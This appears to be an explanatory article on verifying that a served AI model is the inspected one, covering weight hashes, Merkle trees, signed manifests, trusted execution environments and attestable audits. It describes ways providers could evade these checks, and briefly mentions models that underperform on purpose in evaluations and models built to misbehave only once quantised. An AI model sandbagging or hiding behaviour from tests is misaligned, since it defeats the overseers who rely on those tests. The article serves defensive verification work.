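# Proving that a deployed AI model is the one that was inspected: weight hashes and remote attestation

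## What has to be proved, to whom, and with which tools

A large language model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. The weights are stored in large files, and anyone who holds those files can copy, edit or replace them. When an outside body examines a model before release, it works on one saved copy, the inspected snapshot. When a person later sends the model a question, a machine in a data centre runs some set of weights and returns text. Neither the inspector nor the user can see that machine, so both have only the provider's word that its weights are the ones that passed inspection.

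The deployed model can differ from the inspected one for ordinary reasons, mainly cost. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on auditing providers from the outside, treats serving a 4-bit copy in place of a 16-bit model as the cheat that matters for cost. A provider short of capacity can also send part of its traffic to a smaller model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a provider that answers some requests with an older release or a smaller model from the same family, but bills for all of them at the advertised model's rate.

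A deployed model can also differ from the inspected one without bad faith. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) noted that developers often modify a model between the version that outside evaluators test and the version that customers receive. Engineers also sometimes deploy the wrong file. Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute models deliberately, since 11 of the 24 endpoints covered in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity, but this is weak evidence about the large developers.

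### The links in the claim

"Users receive the inspected model" is a chain of separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the rest:

1. The inspector examined these weights.
2. This machine loaded them.
3. This user's request reached that machine.
4. The surrounding settings match the ones the inspector tested.
5. No other machines serve users something else.

A provider can break any one of these without breaking the others. It can load the approved weights on a well-documented machine and send its customers' requests to another one. It can also serve everyone the approved weights but add a system prompt (text placed before the user's message to steer the model) that the inspector never saw. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that changing the system prompt or sampling settings can shift a model's answers enough that some outside tests wrongly report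 a change of model.

The claim about other machines is hard to prove because it asserts an absence. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine that passes every check while its operator starts a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model or no monitoring. The post estimates that in a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, a hidden 1% of capacity would perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, which is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That threshold concerns secret training, and serving a different model to a chosen group of users would take far less computation.

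Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide treaty verification in the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. One part checks that declared uses of AI chips match their declarations, and the other checks that there are no undeclared uses. They add that a party bent on cheating will target the check least likely to catch it, so a regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. The same applies to the chain above.

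How much of the chain someone needs depends on who they are. A user who wants to know which model answered her question doesn't need the claim about other machines, because what other people receive doesn't affect her answer. A regulator who approved the model for public use needs the whole chain, including that claim. A foreign government does too, but it may trust neither the regulator nor the company that made the chips.

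### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

The usual proposal joins two old tools from cryptography to a newer one in hardware.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest, which is 256 bits long for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An inspector can therefore publish the hash of a snapshot to identify the inspected file without revealing any of the weights. However, harmlessly rounding the weights also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show that the model was swapped for another.

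To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

With these two tools alone, a provider can hash the approved file, sign the result, and run something else. To prevent this, something outside the provider's control has to do the hashing and signing on the machine that serves users. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to make this possible. It is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's owner. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The encryption keys stay in registers that even the most privileged software on the machine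 cannot read. Early TEEs held a single small program, but newer processors can protect a whole virtual computer, called a confidential virtual machine, so a provider can run more or less ordinary serving software inside the TEE.

While that software loads, the hardware records a measurement, a hash of the code and configuration. Where the software loads in stages, the record grows by a simple rule:

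m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final measurement depends on every recorded component and their order. In remote attestation, the TEE sends this measurement to a remote party in a report signed with a key held in the hardware.

RAND's guide follows a looser use of "attestation" in AI governance, where the word covers any technical assurance about a model's performance or fairness. A signed measurement gives no such assurance. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, repeats Sadeghi and Stüble's point from 2004 that a program's digest identifies the program but guarantees nothing about what it does. Anything known about the model's behaviour has to come from the inspection.

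### One attestation exchange

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force, 2023) defines the standard names for the parties. The right-hand column applies them to a served model.

| Role | What it does | For a served model |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The TEE on the serving machine |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester measures and signs correctly | The chip manufacturer |
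| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The inspector, or the provider with the inspector's countersignature |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | An audit service, or software on the user's device |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A user, a regulator or a treaty partner |

The entry for the reference value provider differs from commercial practice, where the software vendor usually fills that role. Relying on the vendor does no harm with open software, because a verifier can build the program and compute the expected measurement independently. With a closed program, as Imamura points out, the verifier has to trust the vendor for everything beyond the digest. The same is true of weights that a developer keeps secret. If the model's provider alone supplies the reference value, a match shows that the provider is running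 what it declared, which may not be what was inspected.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) works through an exchange for a public agency that uses a model to assess funding applications. With the nonce step filled in from Birkholz and colleagues, it runs as follows:

1. The agency signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. It enters the manifest in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. These are the reference values.
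2. The TEE starts. The processor measures the software, the weights (or a verifiable pointer to an encrypted copy of them), the rubric, the prompt template and the security settings, and chains the hashes into one measurement, M.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. The processor returns the report A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp), signed with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer.
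5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the nonce against the one it sent, and M against the manifest. If all of them match, it passes a positive result to the relying party.

The result can reach a relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and shows it to each relying party in turn. In the background-check model, each relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its own choice. A chat service with millions of users would probably prefer passports because they take less work, but a passport is already somewhat out of date when a user sees it.

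The nonce stops a provider from replaying an old report, because it shows that the processor signed after the verifier sent the number. The measurement itself may still date from the moment the machine started. In the design of *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE hashes the weights once at startup and uses that digest for every later answer. This is sensible, since hashing a large model again for each question would be far too slow, but the proof then depends on the measured software leaving no way to change the weights after startup. The timestamp in the report is of limited help, because many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from the host machine.

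### Who might cheat

What an exchange like this is worth depends on what the other side can do. Three adversaries differ enough to need separate treatment.

A careless provider means to serve the inspected model but serves a different one by mistake. For example, one team might quantise the weights and forget to tell another, or a configuration file might point to last month's version. Even a simple hash comparison on the provider's own machines, with no special hardware, would catch many of these mistakes, because nobody is trying to defeat it.

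One kind of dishonest provider rents its machines from a cloud company, so it controls all the software on them but has no physical access to the chips. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes such a provider as wanting the lowest serving cost it can get away with, and ranks its methods by effort. The simplest is to swap models without examining the traffic. A more careful provider recognises known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, and the most ambitious tries to reproduce the genuine model's pattern of answers. Attestation ought to be strongest against this kind of provider, as long as the cloud company does not help with the fraud, because the provider's software cannot reach the signing key inside the chip.

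The host is the organisation with physical control of the machines, and it may be a state. Birkholz and colleagues observe that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust hardware on its own premises and distrust the same hardware on somebody else's. According to Gloria Z, the threat in confidential computing is an operator who cuts corners for money, whereas the threat to a treaty is a government that may have access to the data centre, influence over chip vendors and an intelligence service. A developer that runs models in its own data centres also counts as an untrusted host, even if it is honest, because a proof that works only if the host is honest adds little to the host's word.

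### The idea in work on international agreements

The case where the host is a state has become a practical concern. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

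Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for MIRI with such a pair of rivals in mind. They list "proof of same model for training, evaluation, and deployment" among the building blocks of a verifiable agreement. In the TEE version, the hardware hashes the weights and the code that runs them, and an inspector compares the hash from the evaluation with the hashes from training and deployment. To link the weights to the training, a verifier could re-run parts of it and compare the hash of the resulting weights.

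They rate the feasibility of this version as medium, meaning that it needs some technical innovation, but no more than fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They estimate that design and implementation would take 1 to 4 years, given political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

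Their reasons are mixed. The method is solved in principle and was, in their view, very close to production-ready. But they could not tell whether TEEs on existing AI chips can be made secure enough against a state, or whether new chips would be needed. NVIDIA had not designed the feature on its H100 chip to resist advanced physical attacks, and at the time it worked only on a single chip, which is not enough for a frontier model. They note that the same general approach could run without TEEs but would be easier to spoof. They also list a signed audit trail of every change to a model, estimated at 1 to 3 years, and repeating the evaluations on the deployed model, estimated at under a year. Repeating the evaluations requires access to that model, which a government is unlikely to grant for a system it uses in secret.

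Counted from November 2024, the range runs from late 2025 to late 2028. MIRI's *Summary* of the report (March 2026) repeats the judgement that minimal versions will probably arrive soon and that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, but it gives no new estimate in years. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the hardware. They think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and that a remedy might mean replacing millions of chips. Gloria Z, writing in June 2026, finds TEEs unacceptably vulnerable in the treaty setting but considers the faults fixable, and also gives no date.

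The single range seems to cover two different jobs. One is building the software and the procedure, and the short end looks about right for that, since Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run private AI services on confidential virtual machines. The other is making chips that a state would trust in a rival's hands. Four years from 2024 looks optimistic for that, because new chips take years to become a significant share of the world's computing power.

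## Committing to the inspected weights

At the end of an inspection, the inspector should hash the tested copy rather than rely on the developer's hash. Hashing is quick. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from TEEs, took about four minutes to package and hash a 183 GB model, and under 14 minutes for a 554 GB model.

### Two ways to forge a match

The commitment relies on two properties that the US standards agency defines in NIST's *Hash Functions*, and each rules out a different cheat.

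The first is second-preimage resistance, which stops a provider from building a cheaper or altered model with the same hash as one the inspector has already approved.

The second property is collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. This prevents a developer from preparing a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash before the inspection, then submitting the harmless one and deploying the other.

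Collisions are easier to find than second preimages because the attacker can vary both files. For SHA-256, a collision takes about 2^128 attempts. A second preimage takes up to 2^256, but fewer for long files. NIST's formula gives about 2^225 for a 140 GB file hashed in one pass. Both attacks are far from feasible. The older SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits of collision resistance, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. The commitment therefore has to name its hash function, and the inspector should refuse a weak one, because the developer makes the files and so has the opportunity to prepare a collision.

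### A Merkle tree for 140 GB of weights

One hash over the whole file would identify it, but anyone checking a small part would have to read all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes a Linux feature that uses such a tree to check disks. With the same layout, software would split 140 GB of weights (roughly a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight) into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and hash each one. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fill another 4 KB block. The software would then hash those blocks and repeat the process until a single block remains.

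| Level | Hashes at this level | 4 KB blocks that hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,179,688 (one per block of weights) | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 1 |

The hash of the last block is the 32-byte Merkle root. The four levels together take about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the weights' size, which agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured. Tinfoil's software groups 128 hashes at a time. Its explanation, like most introductions, describes joining hashes in pairs, which would need 26 levels here.

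To check one block of weights, a verifier that already has the root does the following:

1. It hashes the block.
2. It reads the level 1 block that covers this position and compares the stored hash with the one it computed.
3. It hashes that level 1 block and compares the result with the entry at level 2, then does the same from level 2 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 4.
4. It hashes the level 4 block and compares the result with the root.

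This check takes five hash computations and 16 KB of tree data. If someone changes a weight, the comparison in step 2 fails. If they also change the stored hash to match, the comparison with level 2 fails, and so on up to the root, which they cannot change because the inspector has published it. A serving machine can run the same check on every block it reads from disk.

The root also depends on the block size and on a salt, a value the software adds to each block before hashing. Hashing identical weights with a different block size or salt produces a different root, so the inspector has to record both settings with the root.

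### What else to include

The weights alone don't determine what a model does. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signed manifest, a list of all the model's files with their hashes. Separate signatures would allow a provider to combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer, since both would pass. The main items besides the weights are these:

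| Component | What it does | What can go wrong if the commitment omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered tokens and back | Exchanging the numbers for "yes" and "no" could reverse the model's answers |
| Architecture and configuration files | Set how the layers fit together and how the model keeps track of word order | A wrong position setting could spoil answers to long documents while short tests look normal |
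| Chat template | Turns a conversation into one text, with markers for each speaker | A provider could insert an instruction into every conversation |
| Adapters | Add a small set of extra weights to a base model | An adapter could undo safety training while the base weights still match their hash |

Adapters need particular care because they are small, easy to attach, and can change a model's behavior without changing its base weights. Someone could train an adapter to make a model less safe, and a hash of the base weights alone would not detect it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses adapters to stop a model from repeating private information, so its model hash covers the base model and the adapter together.

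A chat template that fills in the current date gives the model slightly different text each day, even though the file's hash stays the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to fix the date in the template of Meta's Llama model to make test runs comparable. The inspector should at least record which date it used.

The manifest also has to be complete. If the verifier checks only the listed files, a provider can put an extra adapter in the same folder and still pass. CoSAI suggests that sites distributing models could reject components the manifest doesn't cover. Tinfoil packs everything into one read-only disk image and computes the root over the whole image, so any added file changes the root.

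### Why one model can have many hashes

A hash identifies a sequence of bytes, and engineers can store the same model as many different sequences. Large models usually come as several files, or shards. Splitting the weights into 30 shards instead of 15 changes the hash of nearly every file without changing a single weight. Converting the files to another inference engine's format has the same effect.

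In one experiment, Kaya took the rounded weights of two 4-bit models and stored the same values in a 16-bit format. The bytes were completely different, but the 16-bit versions chose the same first token as the 4-bit ones on 100% of prompts for one model and 99.5% for the other.

A provider and an inspector can agree on a canonical format so that harmless repackaging doesn't change the commitment. Tinfoil's software downloads a specified version of a public model, arranges the folder in a standard way and builds the disk image reproducibly, so anyone who repeats the process should get the same root. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired in October 2026, would hash the weight tensors (blocks of weights, such as single matrices) in a canonical order. Re-sharding the files would not change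 this hash. However, the proposal's formula covers only the tensors' contents, and a matrix of 4 rows by 6 columns can have the same bytes as one of 6 by 4, so the commitment would also have to fix names, shapes and number formats.

Hashing a disk image seems better for a serving machine, because the operating system can check blocks without parsing the model format. However, every repackaging needs a new root hash. An inspector can approve the new hash with little work if it can convert the old and new versions to a common format and confirm that all the numbers match.

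### Do the results hold for a quantised copy?

Quantisation changes the values of the weights, so a canonical format can't make the hashes match. The inspector has to ask whether its findings still apply to the quantised copy. They probably do for 8-bit copies, but the recent evidence on 4-bit copies is too mixed to assume that they do.

Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantised copies. After correcting for the number of tests, Kaya found no significant change in the refusal or compliance rate of any 8-bit copy. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get round a model's refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not simply become safer. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce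 harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, and the increase was larger by human labels. The third model showed no significant change.

To find out why, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. On average these had almost no effect, so the result depended on the particular pattern of rounding. A widely used 4-bit format called Q4_K_M did not shift either of the two affected models, so the number of bits is a poor guide to whether a copy is safe to approve.

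*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger losses. Among 51 combinations of model and format, nine copies roughly kept or improved their quality scores but refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often. A provider that checked only quality could have deployed all nine. Seven of them were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common quantisation methods.

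The two studies disagree even about Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate fell by 23 points for the AWQ copy and 21 points for the GPTQ copy. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy showed no significant change and the GPTQ copy complied with somewhat fewer jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts and different copies, and either difference could explain the gap. If the copies explain it, approving a quantization method is not enough, and the inspector has to approve the exact file.

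Neither study tested a model larger than about 7 billion parameters. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantisation methods, so frontier models may degrade less. It also reports that quantisation-aware training, which trains the model further so that rounding affects it less, tends to weaken safety.

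The changes described so far are accidental, but a dishonest developer could cause them deliberately. Kaya notes that Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 and 2025 that someone can construct a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantised. An inspector that approved the full-precision model and let the developer quantise it later would miss the misbehaviour.

The simplest remedy is to inspect the file that the provider will serve. If the provider needs several versions for different machines, the inspector could examine one in full, compare the others with it on the same safety tests, and approve a separate root for each version. The inspector should compare overall rates rather than individual answers, because even with Kaya's 8-bit copies, the answers to 3 to 10% of prompts received a different label with no significant change in the overall rate. A signed record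 of the conversion could show which original a copy came from, but not that the copy is equally safe.

### Secret weights

A developer can publish the root of a secret model because hashes have another property on NIST's list, preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. The root still reveals a little, because anyone with a candidate file can package it the same way and compare roots. A match would show that a leaked copy is genuine or that a supposedly new model is an unmodified public one. A changed root shows that something in the package has changed, and a public manifest shows which file.

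A published hash is more likely to reveal the contents of a small file than the weights. A chat template or configuration file may have so few plausible versions that an outsider can hash them all and look for a match. Hashing the file together with a secret random salt prevents this, but the developer then has to give the salt to anyone who needs to check the file.

Someone must also keep the reference copy. Tinfoil lets the owner of a private model build the disk image and publish its root hash, which users can check to verify that they get the same model each time. Because this reference value comes from the provider alone, a match doesn't show that the model is the one that was inspected.

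The inspector does not strictly need to keep the copy it tested, because in a dispute the developer can produce the file and the inspector can hash it again, which would expose a substitute. But nobody can recover a deleted file from its hash, and a developer that feared a second examination could claim to have lost the file. An inspector that keeps the weights avoids this problem but has to protect them from theft. One reasonable compromise is for the inspector to store an encrypted copy while an independent third party holds the key. A thief would then have to steal from both, and the developer could not block a new examination on its own.

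### What a signature adds

A hash needs a signature to show who vouches for it, because whoever controls the web page that displays the hash can replace it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The format puts the manifest and one signature covering all of it in a separate file, so the signer doesn't have to alter the model. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

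Signers can use their own long-lived keys, but anyone who steals such a key can sign anything in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, describes its alternative in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The signer proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry if it monitors the log.

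Model signing mainly protects people who download a model from tampering that happens after the developer publishes it. Here the developer itself may cheat, so its signature alone adds little. The inspector should sign the manifest too, so that neither party can later deny which files the developer submitted and the inspector examined.

Even together, the two signatures give no assurance about the model's behaviour, and they apply only to the files somebody checked, as they were at the time of the check. Tinfoil warns that a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a host) can alter the disk afterwards.

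## Linking the hash to what the inspection found

A signed manifest shows which files the inspector examined, but users and regulators want to know how the model behaves. Sadeghi and Stüble raised this problem for ordinary computers in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* in 2004. New chips could report a hash of a computer's software, so a film seller, for example, could ask for that hash before sending a film. To interpret it, the seller would in theory have to analyse every operating system at every patch level. They expected that sellers would instead accept a few mainstream configurations and shut out the rest, perhaps including Linux. But the seller only wanted to know whether the computer, whatever its configuration, had a certain property, such as keeping programs strictly apart.

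Their basic solution is a property certificate:

cert = Sign(sk_TTP; S₀, P)

Here S₀ is the hash of a configuration, P is the property, and sk_TTP is the private key of a third party that both sides trust. The paper also considers hardware that would determine the properties by itself, but describes this as difficult, if not impossible. Someone therefore has to evaluate the configuration and sign the result.

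For an AI model, S₀ is the hash of the manifest and P is a finding, such as a score on a named test. The inspector can certify several hashes for the same finding to cover repackaged copies. P should be specific, because a certificate that a model is "safe" would be hard to check. Baker and colleagues point out that even with a specific score, someone must separately determine whether the rule based on it addresses the actual risk.

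The weak point is the third party. Imamura notes that its signature on a property certificate doesn't prove that any inspection took place. Outsiders can repeat the tests only if the weights are public. If the weights are secret, even the inspector may struggle to get access. Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and inspectors don't want to show developers test questions that could end up in training data. Several groups have therefore proposed running the inspection inside a TEE, so that the hardware signs a record of the model, the test and the result.

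### Running the audit inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a model provider, an auditor and users who don't trust one another or the cloud company, but who must all trust the maker of the TEE. The auditor agrees the audit code and test data with a regulator beforehand, and the provider never sees either.

Each stage opens in the same way. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a new pair of keys, and signs a report containing its measurement and public key. Anyone who wants to send it a secret file checks the report and then encrypts the file so that only this TEE can open it. The stages continue as follows:

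1. **Prepare (optional).** The provider sends the full model, M. The TEE quantises it into a smaller copy, M_q, hashes both, and publishes a signed statement that M_q came from M.
2. **Audit.** The provider sends M_q, and the auditor sends its code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements, and publishes one overall result, R.
3. **Inference.** A new TEE downloads the earlier statements from a transparency log and includes them in its own report. The provider loads M, and the TEE shuts down if the hash doesn't match. The user checks the report, sends an encrypted prompt, and gets back the answer with a signed receipt.

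| Stage | What the signed statement ties together | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hash of M, hash of M_q | M_q is a quantised copy of M |
| Audit | Hash of M_q, hash of the audit code and data, R | M_q scored R on this audit |
| Inference | Hash of M, prompt, answer, R | This answer came from M, whose quantised copy scored R |

A user who receives a harmful answer can take the receipt to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

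In the paper's text, the TEE signs the result, R, together with the hashes, but in the pseudocode it signs only the hashes and publishes R separately. Implementations should follow the text, because otherwise a dishonest provider could publish a better score next to a genuine signature.

The hash also has to cover the code that runs the model, as Schnabl and colleagues require. If that code is secret and no hash covers it, a provider could write one version for the audit and another for the public. But a hash can't rule out that the model itself behaves differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite earlier work on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and such a model would have the same hash during testing and in deployment.

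### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, which has ordinary processors but no GPU. They ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news summaries (XSum) and replies to real user messages (ToxicChat). For comparison, they also ran the same copy outside an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU.

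| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, 16-bit, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor, not the enclave, with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12). At these rates, a test that needs a million tokens would take about six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

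Most of this difference comes from the missing GPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the unprotected machine. It cost about twice as much because the researchers had to rent a larger machine, part of which is reserved for the host system.

Some newer NVIDIA GPUs have their own TEE support, which should greatly reduce the overhead of audits. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that the overhead in a production system could be as small as fivefold. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's figure of under 5% for computation on the H100. NVIDIA's figure may be too low, but even a fivefold overhead would be acceptable for an audit that runs once per model.

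### Can an audit of the 4-bit copy stand for the full model?

In this protocol, the provider can audit M_q, a smaller copy of M, and then serve M. Schnabl and colleagues describe auditing the smaller copy as a valid approximation, but they give little evidence for this.

The 4-bit copy in the enclave scored lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, partly because the scoring program couldn't read some answers. Excluding those, the 4-bit copy scored 57.4%. An auditor who tests a weaker copy for dangerous capabilities would still risk underestimating the full model.

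For toxicity, the team compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies outside the enclave. A classifier marked 10, 12 and 11 answers as toxic, respectively, out of 500 from each copy. The team suggests that quantisation may have little effect on toxicity, but with so few toxic answers, the rate would have had to roughly double before the difference stood out from chance. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts were jailbreak attempts, or about nine in 500, so the test provides very little evidence about refusals. It also provides little evidence about riskier 4-bit formats, because the 4-bit copy used Q4_K_M, which looked harmless in Kaya's tests too.

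A dishonest developer could exploit the substitution, because rounding turns many slightly different full models into the same 4-bit copy. The developer could start with a well-behaved 4-bit copy and adjust the full weights until the full model misbehaves, keeping the changes small enough that the weights still round to the same copy. The Prepare statement and the audit result would both be genuine, but users would receive a model that nobody had tested. Egashira and colleagues used the same freedom to hide misbehaviour that appears only after quantisation. Hiding it in the full model instead looks about as feasible, though they did not set out to show that.

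The auditor should therefore test the exact file that users will get, as with any quantised copy. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with TEE support could run their Llama model unquantised, but that models too large for one GPU would still need the preparation step. This matters most for frontier models, which *Double Blind Evals* describes as growing beyond trillions of parameters. The paper lists audits across many machines as future work.

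### When the developer runs the audit

The design by Imamura, from October 2026, assumes that the developer itself may supply false reference values. It uses two tools that run in TEEs and whose code or finished programs are public. One performs an attestable build, an idea from Hugenroth and colleagues (2025): it compiles secret source code and signs a statement that ties the source's hash to the measurement of the finished program. The other performs an attestable audit: it tests the same source code and signs a statement that ties its hash to the results. The full protocol has seven steps:

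1. The developer puts its source code through both tools and receives a build certificate and an audit certificate.
2. It deploys the finished program.
3. It sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The verifier attests the running machine and obtains its measurement, m.
5. The verifier works out the build tool's expected measurement from the public release and checks the build certificate against it. This shows that source code with hash h produces a program with measurement m_B.
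6. It checks the audit certificate in the same way, which shows that source code with hash h received these results.
7. It checks that both certificates name the same source hash and build settings, and that m_B equals m.

Without the last step, a developer could combine a good audit of one program with the build certificate of another. The verifier learns the audit settings and results but never sees the source code or the finished program. The certificates don't need a nonce, because each records a completed computation. Only the attestation of the running machine has to be fresh.

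Imamura also applies the design to a secret language model behind an open-source server. This case needs no build certificate, because weights aren't compiled. A TEE with a GPU hashes the weights, runs a benchmark, such as one for resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the model's input), and signs the score. When the model is deployed, the hardware measures the server software, and the server hashes the weights it loads and adds that hash to its report. A verifier can trust the reported hash because the server's code is open to read. The verifier then looks for an audit certificate with the same hash.

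So far Imamura has built only a small demonstration, which scans a Python script for security flaws inside Intel SGX, an older type of TEE. The language model case is still a design, but it should work because its parts already exist separately.

Its main weakness for AI audits is that the developer can run many audits and show only the good ones. Imamura acknowledges this and recommends that verifiers prescribe the audit settings they will accept. That stops a developer from choosing an easy test, but the developer can still repeat a hard test, which can work because a model's answers usually vary from run to run. A model with a one in five chance of passing each time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

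A developer can also test many versions of a model and keep the best. *Double Blind Evals* cites a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that one lab tested 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published the top scorer. Deploying the best version is reasonable, but its score will partly reflect luck, and a certificate for that version alone doesn't show that 26 others were tested.

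Schnabl and colleagues' protocol makes repeated runs easier to detect because the auditor takes part in each one. Each TEE creates a new key, so the auditor has to encrypt and send its test again and can count the runs. If the developer runs the audit alone, the tool could record the hashes of the weights and the test in a transparency log before it starts. A log entry without a result would then reveal an abandoned run. Schnabl and colleagues' TEE already publishes a report when it starts, but that report doesn't identify the model.

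In Imamura's design, the audit settings are public, so the developer also knows the test in advance. This does little harm when the audit checks a mathematical proof about a program. It matters much more when the audit uses test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them well. If the developer might cheat, an audit with secret questions from an outside auditor is clearly better.

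### Knowing what the measured code does

All of these designs depend on knowing what the audit tool and the server software do, so someone has to connect their measurements to code that people can examine. There are three main ways to do this:

| Method | What the developer reveals | How a verifier gets the reference value | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The source code and build instructions | Builds the program again and hashes it | Reviewers may miss a flaw in the source |
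| Attestable build | Hashes and a signed certificate | Checks the certificate from the build TEE | The TEE or build tools may be compromised, and the source may stay secret |
| Published image | The finished program, with or without its source | Hashes the program | Reviewers may miss a flaw that is hard to find without the source |

Reproducible builds give the strongest evidence. Anyone who starts from the same source gets the same program, bit for bit, so a single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. They are hard to achieve because the build must not depend on anything that changes or that outsiders lack. Google's Confidential Space, a TEE service on its cloud, does not meet this requirement. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the source of its operating system is open and outside parties have validated the build process, but outsiders can't reproduce the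 individual builds because these take private signing keys as an input.

An attestable build avoids this difficulty because the program needs to come out of the TEE only once. The source can also stay secret, but then the certificate shows only that source code with a certain hash produced the program. The verifier still needs an audit to learn anything about what that code does.

Publishing the finished program without its source code is a compromise. A verifier can compute the measurement from the program, and security researchers can analyse it. The best-known example is Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI requests in its data centres. Outsiders can inspect the service's software, which is why Schnabl and colleagues compare it with their own audit environment. However, a deliberate flaw is usually much harder to find in a finished program than in its source.

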